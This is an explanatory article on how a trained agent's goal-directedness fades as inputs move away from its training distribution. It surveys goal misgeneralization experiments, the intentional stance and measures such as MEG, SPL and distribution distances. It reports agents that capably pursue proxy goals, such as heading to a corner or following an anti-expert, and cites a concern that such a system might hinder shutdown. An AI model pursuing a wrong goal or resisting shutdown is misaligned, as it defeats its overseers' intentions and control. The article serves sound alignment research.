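# How a trained agent's goal-directedness weakens as inputs move away from its training distribution

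## What it means for an agent to become less purposeful

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it reward. An agent trains in a limited range of situations and often performs badly in others. Researchers have described two kinds of failure in some detail. The agent may lose its skills, or it may keep them but use them to pursue the wrong goal. A third possibility has received less attention. The agent may still tend towards its goal, but more weakly as its surroundings become less like those it trained in, until its behavior has no discernible purpose.

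The usual example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse is a program that receives a picture of the maze at every step and moves one square up, down, left or right. Its policy, in practice a neural network, turns the picture into a probability for each move. At one junction the policy might give 0.94 to "right" and 0.02 to each of the others. Training adjusts the network so that moves that led to reward become more probable.

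One run through a maze is an episode, and the total reward the mouse collects in it is the return. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return more generally as the sum of rewards from a given time step onwards, and researchers often give later rewards slightly less weight. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find colored shapes in 8×8 mazes. An agent received 1 for reaching the right shape and −0.1 for every other move, and an episode lasted at most 200 moves. With cheese in place of the shapes, a mouse that arrives on its tenth move has a return of 0.1, one that arrives on its thirtieth has −1.9, and one that never arrives has −20.

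### Moving the mouse to a strange maze

The training distribution is the range of mazes the mouse met in training, together with how often each kind came up. Suppose these mazes were all small, all in the same colors, and all had the cheese in the upper right corner. Making the maze three times the size, coloring it green, or moving the cheese would each be a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs an agent trained on and those it meets later.

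Researchers use "distributional shift" loosely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some mean a mismatch between the paths agents take and others a mismatch between old data and new, and that neither usage specifies what changed in the world. They list five things that can change, all with counterparts in the maze: the starting situation, how the maze looks to the mouse, the link between the move it picks and the move it makes, how the maze responds (a slippery floor, for example), and what earns the reward. In published results and in their own small experiments, the ranking of training methods depended on which of the five had changed. A claim that an agent is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of change.

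Distance from training is a number that measures how unlike the training inputs a new input or environment is. There are several ways to compute it, and they can disagree. For example, a small green maze is probably further from the training mazes than a very large maze in familiar colors if the images are compared pixel by pixel, but the large maze is further if distance is based on the number of moves needed to reach the cheese.

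If the mouse finds the cheese in an unfamiliar maze, both its skills and its goal have carried over.

Under distribution shift, an agent may stay competent but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a simulated mouse on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still navigated without a wrong turn to the corner and ignored cheese that lay elsewhere. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either goal. They also saw goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level.

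Alternatively, the agent may lose its skills, which is a capability failure. The mouse gets stuck against a wall or moves at random, and no longer acts competently towards any goal. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with an agent whose view of the game they had distorted by changing the contrast. Their paper has a clearer example, a policy that has memorized one route from start to goal and behaves randomly everywhere else, so moving the starting square is enough to make it fail.

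Fading is a gradual fall in goal-directedness as inputs move away from the training distribution, without a sudden loss or a clean change of goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes might choose correctly at nine junctions out of ten in a maze slightly larger than the training mazes. In a maze twice the size, it might choose correctly at seven or eight and double back often, but still end up near the cheese more often than not. In a vast, oddly colored maze, it might do barely better than chance, with a slight tendency toward the cheese that would be noticeable over a thousand runs. These figures are invented, but they show what sort of evidence would count. Plotting a measure of behavior against distance from training gives a degradation curve, on which fading appears as a gradual decline.

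Langosco and colleagues suspect that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than capability failure, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. If they are right, it would be useful to know how far from training an agent can still capably pursue a goal. If its goal-directedness fades with distance, that puts some limit on both the harm a wrong goal can do and the good a right goal can do in very unfamiliar surroundings.

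### Ascribing goals because they predict

This account depends on the agent having a purpose, and it is not obvious that a maze-running program has one. The usual way around this difficulty comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could work from the physics of the machine (the physical stance), from knowledge of its program (the design stance), or from the assumption that it will make the best move available, given the aim of winning and the information it has (the intentional stance). Against a good chess program, only the intentional stance is practical. Whether the computer really wants to win makes no difference to the prediction.

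People routinely predict what an animal will do from its goals. Someone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another can tell which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or training.

Dennett imagines another mouse, which a psychologist has trained with food to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. Moving the bar an inch further away creates a small distribution shift. If the mouse has learned only a set of movements, it should take four steps and poke at empty air. If it is after the food, it should take a fifth step. Dennett thinks it obvious that a mouse would take the fifth step. We can't assume the same of a neural network, and the policy that memorized a route behaves like a mouse that stops after four steps.

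The intentional stance is easy to misuse. For example, one can always correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by crediting it with the desire to do so. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replies that ascribing this desire doesn't help predict the lectern's behavior, since everyone already knew what it would do. A goal is worth ascribing when it yields predictions that would be hard to get otherwise. He adds that we can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is a perfectly objective matter. He also finds "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a creature with a rich picture of its world, only differences of degree, though very large ones.

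An agent can also become less purposeful by degrees. In the 1971 paper, Dennett says that as an observer discovers more flaws in a creature's reasoning, predicting its behaviour from its beliefs and desires gets more cumbersome, until the observer gives up this method and asks how the creature is built. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this process with six copies of the same design, five black bars made out of 900 dots, to which a computer added varying amounts of random noise. The bars are plain in the cleanest copy, grainy but visible in others, and impossible to see in the worst.

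By his test, a pattern is present if describing it takes less information than listing every dot. "Bars, except for these few dots" is a short description. As the exceptions multiply, the description grows as long as the full list, and by then there is no pattern. The same test applies to a mouse's path. "It goes to the cheese, except at the fourth and ninth junctions" is a good short description of a mouse that is slightly lost. For a badly lost mouse, listing the exceptions takes as much information as listing every turn.

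Goal-directedness is the degree to which behavior is well explained as an attempt to bring about some outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this as how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. In one example, a mouse stands between two places where the cheese might be. It scores 0.69 if it always goes the right way, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. One wrong turn in five therefore lowers the score by nearly three quarters, so a steep degradation curve can reflect a fairly small change in behavior.

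Some philosophers doubt that such a number measures anything objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every route is then equally good, so aimless wandering and determined search look alike. They also ask whether the goal to test is getting this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether the mouse must get it now or could get it later. They conclude that a score reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system it models.

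Dennett could accept much of this objection. Somebody has to choose the goal, but they don't decide how well it predicts what the mouse does. The objection still matters in practice. If the cheese is placed further from the old corner in each new maze, a mouse that keeps heading for that corner will seem to become less purposeful when scored against "go to the cheese", while its score against "go to the corner" will stay the same. Any claim that purpose has faded is therefore about a particular goal or list of goals, and a critic can always ask what was missing from the list.

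### Purpose, return and competence

A falling return does not by itself show a loss of purpose, because return also depends on the size of the maze. In a large maze, the shortest path to the cheese may be sixty moves long. Under Brown and Young's reward scheme, a mouse that takes this path has a return of −4.9, lower than the −1.9 of the mouse that dithered through a small maze.

A low return does not mean that the agent has no goal. Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small grid world by comparing how probable each path would be if the policy had a goal with how probable it would be if it had none. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy that went to the wrong square was goal-directed, the same as for the policy that always reached the right one. The probability for the policy that got stuck was 0.07. However, the test sorts policies into agents and non-agents, so it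 is poorly suited to a mouse that gradually becomes less goal-directed. The mouse would presumably count as an agent in mildly strange mazes and as a non-agent in very strange ones, and its classification would change somewhere in between even if its behavior changed only gradually.

Competence is hard to separate from purpose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates them by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. An agent that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. An agent that is poor at measuring blocks will not build the best possible tower, but it can still be fully goal-directed. By the same reasoning, a short-sighted mouse that patiently tries every opening in a maze has lost ability but not purpose, although someone who only counted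 its wrong turns would think it had lost both.

The method requires knowing the agent's abilities, which are often uncertain in an unfamiliar environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents built on language models, including leading ones, did poorly in grid worlds they could only partly see and needlessly retraced their steps. Either limited ability or weak goal-directedness would produce that behavior. The experimenters avoided this ambiguity by letting the agent see the whole grid. Likewise, a mouse that makes more wrong turns may have become less goal-directed, or it may lack the ability to find its way.

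### Persist, fade or break off

Suppose we have chosen a goal, a measure of goal-directedness and a measure of distance, and we move the mouse step by step away from the mazes it was trained on. Does its goal-directedness persist, fade or stop abruptly? There are at least four more considered answers than the naive expectation, mentioned by Brown and Young, that agents will act erratically outside their training distribution.

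There are four views of how a trained agent, such as a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, becomes less purposeful as its inputs become less familiar. On the first, the agent stays purposeful until it loses its skills, whether it is pursuing the right goal or a wrong one. The second is based on a general tendency of neural networks: as inputs become stranger, the output drifts towards a single default, roughly what the network would give if it had to ignore its input. The mouse's moves therefore depend less and less on where the cheese is. On the third, which is more concerned with the length and difficulty of tasks, errors come to consist less of steadily pursuing a wrong goal and more of inconsistency, so the same mouse in the same maze goes wrong differently on each attempt. On the fourth, the decline looks gradual only because it is averaged over many runs. On any single run the mouse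 does well until it abruptly fails, and stranger mazes only make these failures more common.

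## How distance, efficiency and goal-directedness are measured

The four views predict differently shaped degradation curves. To draw a curve, an experimenter freezes a trained agent's policy so that it stops learning, then builds a series of environments that are less and less like the training environments and assigns each a numerical distance from them. The agent runs many episodes in each environment, and the experimenter plots the average of some measure of its behavior against distance.

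This recipe doesn't specify how to measure distance or goal-directedness. Depending on which measures the experimenter picks, the same agent's goal-directedness can seem to fade steadily, collapse, or hold up well over a long distance.

### Distance from training

The simplest horizontal axis is a setting that the experimenter controls, such as the width of the maze or the amount of noise in the picture that the mouse receives. Anyone can reproduce it, but settings of different kinds have no common unit. Wibowo and colleagues discuss a published benchmark in which a simulated running robot was trained without noise and then tested with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the robot's observations reduced its return by 84%, and 0.15 reduced it by 89%. The same two amounts of noise in its movements reduced its return by 34% and 47%. Noise of 0.10 may be a bigger change to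 observations than to movements, so these results don't establish that the robot copes better with noise in its movements.

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" are not units either. Wibowo and colleagues also collected results for tasks with a simulated robot hand. For agents trained by a method called PIE-G, the loss in success rate rose from about 24% under the easy version of a color change to 30% under the hard version, and from about 17% to 81% for a change of camera view. For another method, SGQN, the loss rose from 30% to 64% with color and from 18% to 43% with the camera. The pattern of decline therefore depends on both the agent and the part of the environment that changes. Agents trained by VRL3 lost all their success under both versions of the color change. Their success rate would appear on a graph as a flat line at zero, so a flat degradation curve is a sign of robustness only if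 it is also high.

An experiment can vary the training levels instead of the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually earns the same reward. For example, if the cheese is nearly always in the corner, only the few levels with cheese elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". Each share requires training a separate agent, so the results can show how the training mix affects the goal an agent learns, but not how one agent's behavior changes as its inputs move away from its training distribution.

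A researcher can measure different kinds of input change on one scale by training a classifier, a separate and usually small network, to tell new inputs from training inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses the average probability that the classifier assigns to new inputs being new. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The paper applies this score to noisy photographs, sketches of objects and written product reviews, each compared with its own training data, and plots the outputs of trained networks against it.

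The classifier score can't exceed 1, so all environments that the classifier separates perfectly from the training set get the same score. If the training mazes were all brown, a classifier could recognize any green maze by its color. A green maze with an otherwise familiar layout would score 1, and so would a green maze with no walls and three cheeses. If goal-directedness declined gradually across such mazes, the graph would show a vertical drop at its right-hand edge. The score also reflects any detectable difference, whether or not it matters for the task.

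The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is another way to compare two distributions. It is the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves, which show the share of cases at or below each value. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, applied this idea to an agent that controls the traffic lights in a simulation of an intersection in Orem, Utah. The agent trained on traffic from a single morning hour, with 3,978 vehicles. Tonguz and Taschin divided the vehicles into the eight groups of movements that the lights serve, and compared each group's share of the traffic in training with its share in testing.

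They describe the cumulative version, but their formula takes the largest gap in any one group's share, which can give a different result. If the first two groups on the list each gain five percentage points and the other six each lose a little, the cumulative gap is 0.10 and the largest single-share gap is 0.05. The cumulative version also depends on the order of the groups, which is arbitrary for traffic movements.

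Later hours of the same day had distances of 0.032, 0.067 and 0.069. Throughput, the share of scheduled vehicles that got through the intersection in the hour, was 0.98 in the training hour and fell to 0.89, 0.70 and 0.66 in these later hours. Because the hours also differed in traffic volume, Tonguz and Taschin ran simulations in which they changed one thing at a time. When they kept the number of vehicles fixed and changed the mix, throughput fell as the distance grew. When they kept the mix fixed and varied the number of vehicles from 2,000 to 7,000, throughput was highest near the training volume of about 4,000 and fell on both sides. They call this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.

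In the fixed-mix series, the measured distance was zero throughout because it depends only on the mix, yet performance changed considerably. A distance measure reflects only the differences its designer chose to include, so a decline at zero distance may mean that the designer left out something important.

Whether an agent's performance declines steadily or sharply at first can also depend on the choice of distance, which sets how points are spaced along the axis. Tonguz and Taschin compared their distance with the sum of the gaps over all eight groups. As their distance rose sixfold from 0.02, the sum only doubled from 12%. They found that performance worsened roughly in a straight line with their distance, and they point out that it would not do so with the sum.

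Distance measures can still be useful. On average across many simulated combinations of mix and volume, each increase of 0.02 in the distance added 42% to travel time. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the agent at 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

Many navigation studies plot results against the number of steps to the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend measuring distance along the shortest walkable path instead of in a straight line, since a mouse can be right beside the cheese with a wall in between. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) groups pairs of starting points and goals into short, medium and long journeys. Success fell with distance for every training method, and results on long journeys varied more between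 training runs. But the policy could fail to reach goals at about the same distance for quite different reasons. It led to some of these goals from most places, while for others it led from many places to a competing spot. Averaging over all goals at the same distance hides this difference.

The number of steps to the goal measures how long a task is, not how far it is from the training distribution. A sixty-step journey is familiar to an agent that trained on journeys of that length.

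### Difficulty and novelty

A maze twice the usual size is less familiar to the mouse, but it is also harder, because it has more junctions where the mouse can take a wrong turn. If the mouse succeeds less often there, either novelty or difficulty could be the reason. Novelty is how much an environment differs from the training environments, and difficulty is how hard it would be even for an agent that had trained in it. The two often increase together in experiments, but they do not have to.

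The traffic simulations include an environment that is novel but not harder. An intersection with 2,000 vehicles an hour should be easier to manage than one with 4,000, yet a smaller share of the vehicles got through, most likely because the agent had never encountered such light traffic.

A test can also vary difficulty when it is unknown how novel its inputs are to the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in text versions of grid worlds. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to maze-like. In one set of runs, the model made an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest, and 100% of the time in open grids and 67% in mazes.

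The experimenters then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the starting square with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, no change made a statistically significant difference to any measure. The model's behavior therefore varied with difficulty but not with orientation. This is little evidence about the effect of novelty, however, because nobody measured how similar any of the grids were to the model's training text, and a rotated grid may be exactly as unfamiliar as the original.

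One way to separate difficulty from novelty is to train a second agent in the new environment and compare it with the first. If both do badly, the environment is hard, but if only the first does, the cause is novelty. Another way is to match the test environments on shortest path length and wall density and vary only their appearance. Similarly, for robots that navigate buildings, Anderson and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly how much an agent has explored a test building beforehand, and suggest plotting its performance after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 meters of exploration. This shows how performance changes as the agent becomes more familiar with a building whose difficulty stays the same.

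### Return, success and path efficiency

Return and success rate are the quantities most often plotted on the vertical axis. Success rate doesn't depend on maze size the way return does, but it counts a mouse that walked straight to the cheese the same as one that reached it by accident.

A return is measured against a particular goal, so one policy can have several returns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scores each mouse separately for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner, although the mice were never rewarded for the corner in training. In another environment, where the mouse needs keys to open chests, no simple rule defines the proxy goal, so the paper measures the average number of keys the mouse carries. The levels that distinguish the goals have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for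 their own sake. In two of the three environments, all the training methods produced high returns on levels where the goals coincided, so a degradation curve drawn from such levels would not reveal that the mouse had the wrong goal.

Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length (SPL) to capture how directly an agent reaches its goal. An episode scores 0 if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds, the episode scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took:

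SPL = average over episodes of S × L / max(P, L)

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest path, and P is the length of the agent's path. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. An SPL curve on its own therefore can't distinguish an agent whose paths get longer from one that fails more often.

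To succeed in this scheme, the agent must take a special "done" action within a set distance of the goal. Anderson and colleagues require this because an agent that merely passes the goal while wandering has not shown that it recognizes it. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still describes SPL as a key metric, and pairs the success rate with a more lenient one that counts any episode in which the agent came close enough at some point. A large gap between the two rates suggests that the agent can find the goal but hasn't learned when to stop.

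*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several faults of SPL. A robot that travels 30 meters and stops just short of the target scores 0, as does a robot that never moves. Small variations in where an agent stops can put it just inside the distance limit for success in one episode and just outside in the next, so the average is noisy and needs many episodes. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, because SPL counts only distance traveled, so a confused agent that spins around before each step can still get a perfect score.

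Their last objection, that SPL penalizes the same detour more on a short path than on a long one, matters most for degradation curves. A two-step detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a four-step path, but only to 0.95 on a forty-step path. If the stranger mazes are also larger, the mouse can make more mistakes in them for the same SPL, and the curve will understate its decline. Batra and colleagues conclude that SPL can't be used to compare sets of tasks whose shortest paths differ greatly in length.

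Outside simple grids, the shortest path may be an estimate. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses SPL to test AI models on 180 tasks in Minecraft. It estimates the shortest routes with a search algorithm and a simplified model of player movement. It also records the agent's position about once a second, which can miss some movement and make the agent's path seem shorter than it was.

### Measures of single moves

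An episode yields only one success or failure, but it contains many moves. The share of optimal moves is the number of moves that lie on some shortest path to the goal, divided by all the moves the agent made. The percentages for GPT-OSS-20B are calculated this way. The measure requires an algorithm that can find the best moves, which is easy in a grid but hard in most real tasks. It also compares the agent's performance with a perfect player's, whereas *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares it with what the agent's own abilities would allow.

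An agent that moves at random scores above zero on this measure, and its score depends on the environment. In an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so the agent picks an optimal move half the time. In a narrow maze, usually only one move is optimal, so it picks correctly a quarter of the time. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's decline from open grids to mazes may therefore reflect only the smaller number of optimal moves.

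Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's action probabilities are. It is 0 if the agent always makes the same move in a given situation. With four possible moves, it is highest when all four are equally likely, at 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If goal-directedness fades because the mouse becomes more hesitant, entropy should rise, and the entropy of GPT-OSS-20B's policy did rise with grid size and wall density. But entropy doesn't depend on the goal, so a mouse that always walks into the same wall has an entropy of 0, as does one that always goes straight to the cheese.

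Entropy can also be hard to estimate. A language model that reasons before acting has usually settled on a move by the time it writes one down, so the probability it gives to that move is close to 1 and is a poor measure of its uncertainty. The experimenters instead ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it made each move in each cell. This method is also biased, because a cell that the model crossed only once has an estimated entropy of 0 whatever the policy, and a model that wanders widely in a large grid will cross many cells only once.

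The experimenters also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's policy and an optimal one. This standard measure of how different two probability distributions are ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 nats for ones that never overlap. It depends on the goal because the optimal policy does. However, the experimenters' optimal policy chooses at random among equally good moves. An agent that always goes up when up and right are both optimal therefore has a divergence of 0.22 nats, even though it never makes a mistake. An agent that flips a coin in a corridor where only one direction is right has the same divergence.

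### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure, which scores how well a goal predicts behavior, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To compute it, one first writes the goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. For the mouse with two places to look for cheese, finding the cheese might be worth +1 and missing it −1. Next, one needs a prediction of how a creature with that goal would behave. Assuming that it always makes the best move would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can also want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the competence. For a single choice, these policies have the form

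probability of a move = exp(β × expected utility of the move) / (sum of the same expression over all moves)

The number β measures how strongly the goal influences the agent's choice. At β = 0 all moves are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best move approaches 1. For a sequence of choices the formula is similar, but the value of each move includes the value the agent can expect afterwards.

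Finally, one picks the β that predicts the real policy best, and compares the prediction with random guessing:

MEG = largest value, over all β, of the average total of [log(predicted probability of the move made) − log(1 / number of possible moves)]

The total covers all the decisions in an episode. The best β is the one whose policy earns the same average utility as the actual policy. For a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, this β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which gives the right move a predicted probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

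MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of this measure:

- Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse does not become more purposeful because an experimenter writes down a larger number for cheese.
- MEG is 0 for a policy that chooses at random. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of possible moves, and a policy reaches it by always making the one best move.
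- MEG is 0 for any outcome that the agent's decisions cannot affect.

The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions, which is a problem for degradation curves. A perfect mouse that makes ten four-way choices can score up to 13.9 nats, and one that makes thirty can score up to 41.6. In larger mazes, total MEG could rise even as the mouse makes a larger proportion of mistakes. Dividing by the number of decisions largely fixes this, but makes the score harder to compare with published totals.

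The worst possible policy for achieving a goal has the same MEG as the best possible one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable, given the cheese, as one that always runs towards it, so both count as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance, but they leave out the sign for simplicity. If a mouse drifted from seeking the cheese to avoiding it, its MEG would fall to 0 and then rise again, so plots of MEG should also show success.

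They tested MEG in a four-by-ten grid world with a cliff along the top edge between the start and the goal. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to the cliff. They computed MEG for policies that made a random move some fraction of the time and otherwise played well. They did this once with the environment's reward as the goal, and once without specifying a goal, by training a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy.

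| Fraction of random moves | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as behavior becomes more random, as a measure of fading should, but the decline is far from even. In a separate experiment in the same grid, a perfect policy with a single goal square scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so making a tenth of moves random seems to remove more than nine tenths of the score. The cliff is probably the reason. A high β describes an agent that strongly pursues the reward and would hardly ever step over the edge, so even a few such steps make the best-fitting β low.

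In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the policies perfect and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. MEG for the environment's reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Many more policies now did well by that reward, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the goal was not specified in advance, MEG stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and the network could find a narrower goal that fitted this behavior. A fall in MEG for a fixed goal can therefore reflect an easier task, whereas success rate rises when the task gets easier.

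### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts 10 cells from its goal in a long, straight corridor. At each step it moves one cell towards the goal with probability p and one cell away otherwise. We lower p in equal steps from 1 to 0.5, as a simple model of an agent that becomes less goal-directed as the corridors become less like those it was trained in. We compute MEG by treating each step as a separate choice between moving closer to the goal and moving further away.

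| Probability of a step towards the goal | Net progress per step | Success within 15 steps | SPL within 15 steps | Success within 100 steps | MEG per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |

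The same steady decline produces a differently shaped curve on each of the three measures. Net progress falls in a straight line. Success within 15 steps holds up at first, drops sharply in the middle and then flattens out near zero. MEG falls most steeply at the start, losing nearly half its value once the agent lapses one time in ten, and then levels off. A reader who saw only the success curve might conclude that the agent's competence collapsed somewhere between 0.9 and 0.7. With only the MEG curve, the same reader might conclude that the agent had lost most of its goal-directedness by 0.8, although it was still approaching the goal at more than half its full speed.

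The time limit matters as much as the choice of measure. With 100 steps instead of 15, the agent almost always succeeds until p falls to 0.7, and then its success rate drops abruptly. An experimenter with this curve would say that the agent was robust until it suddenly broke. Even at p = 0.5, when it has no tendency towards the goal, it reaches the goal in about a third of runs because it has time to wander there. Requiring a "done" action would rule out most of these accidental arrivals.

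If the table continued below p = 0.5, MEG would rise as p fell. An agent with p = 0.2 scores 0.19, the same as one with p = 0.8, although it usually moves away from the goal. Policy entropy has the same symmetry, because with two possible moves it equals 0.69 minus MEG.

The corridor is highly simplified. Its cells are all alike, so the agent is equally likely to go wrong in each one, whereas a real agent may do well at most junctions and badly at a few. The MEG of a whole journey would also differ from the per-step figures here, because it would depend on how many steps remain.

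### What researchers have plotted

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that plots measured goal-directedness against measured distance from training for a single trained agent. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but most published curves show only one of the two quantities.

The language-model experiment in grid worlds comes closest to measuring how goal-directedness changes with distance from the training distribution. It plots the share of optimal moves, and the divergence from the optimal policy, against the number of steps to the goal. The share of optimal moves falls roughly linearly up to about 20 steps, after which the data become noisy. With grid size and wall density controlled for, the number of steps matters much only in the larger grids. The decline looks like weakening goal-directedness, but the steps measure distance to the goal, not distance from the training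 distribution, and all the grids may have been about equally familiar to the model.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies policies that receive a goal as part of their input. Its vertical axis, which is unusual, shows how much a small change in the goal would change the chosen action, as a share of the policy's sensitivity to its whole input. An agent that ignored its goal would score 0. Policies trained on more distant goals were less sensitive to the goal at every separation between agent and goal, and were also worse at reaching nearby goals. Comparing policies at a fixed separation holds the length of the task constant, which most success curves do not. But the horizontal axis is again the number of steps to the goal, and the policies being compared were trained differently.

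Tonguz and Taschin measure distance from the training distribution for a single trained agent, but they plot throughput and travel time against it. Throughput could fall because the agent no longer pursues the goal of clearing traffic, or because it still pursues that goal but does so badly. Kang and colleagues also measure distance, but they plot the outputs of networks that classify images and text or predict quantities, and these networks have no goal in an environment.

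Combining MEG with one of these distances would not be straightforward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in a particular set of situations, and can change when those situations change. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A mouse's MEG could therefore change considerably if it took a wrong turn at the entrance to an unfamiliar maze, even if it chose as well as before at every later junction.

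## The view that purpose either survives or goes with the skills

The simplest of the four views is that an agent stays purposeful until it loses its skills. On a degradation curve, goal-directedness would stay high for some distance from the training distribution and then drop sharply.

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) plots this account on two axes. Researchers usually treat robustness as one number, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its training distribution. Mikulik suggested two measures, roughly how well the system's capabilities carry over and how well its objective still matches the one it was trained on. Like Langosco and colleagues, he thought a capable system with the wrong objective was more dangerous than one that simply breaks, because it might hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, and we might prefer some systems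 to fail completely in new situations.

### One agent that fails in both ways

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. Another team had trained it in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and colored spheres. It earned reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changed every episode, and lost reward for wrong visits. During training, a bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

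When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it past the obstacles as skillfully as before. The agent's reward became more and more negative, even though it could observe its past reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

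There is good reason to expect an agent to keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. Steering around obstacles helps in every training episode, whatever the agent is trying to reach, so training teaches it thoroughly. But following the bot earned nearly the same reward as seeking the right order, much as going to the corner and going to the cheese did for the mouse, so training did little to favor the intended goal.

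*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the argument with a policy that plans using two models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world should make the policy more competent in new situations. If the model of what is rewarding is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the policy better at reaching the wrong goal. In such a policy, there is no particular reason for the goal to weaken as inputs move further from the training distribution.

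However, the planner's model of the world could still get worse gradually, and its plans would get worse with it. Separating skills from goals explains why an agent can fail in two ways, but not why either failure should be sudden.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always beside the wall at the right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

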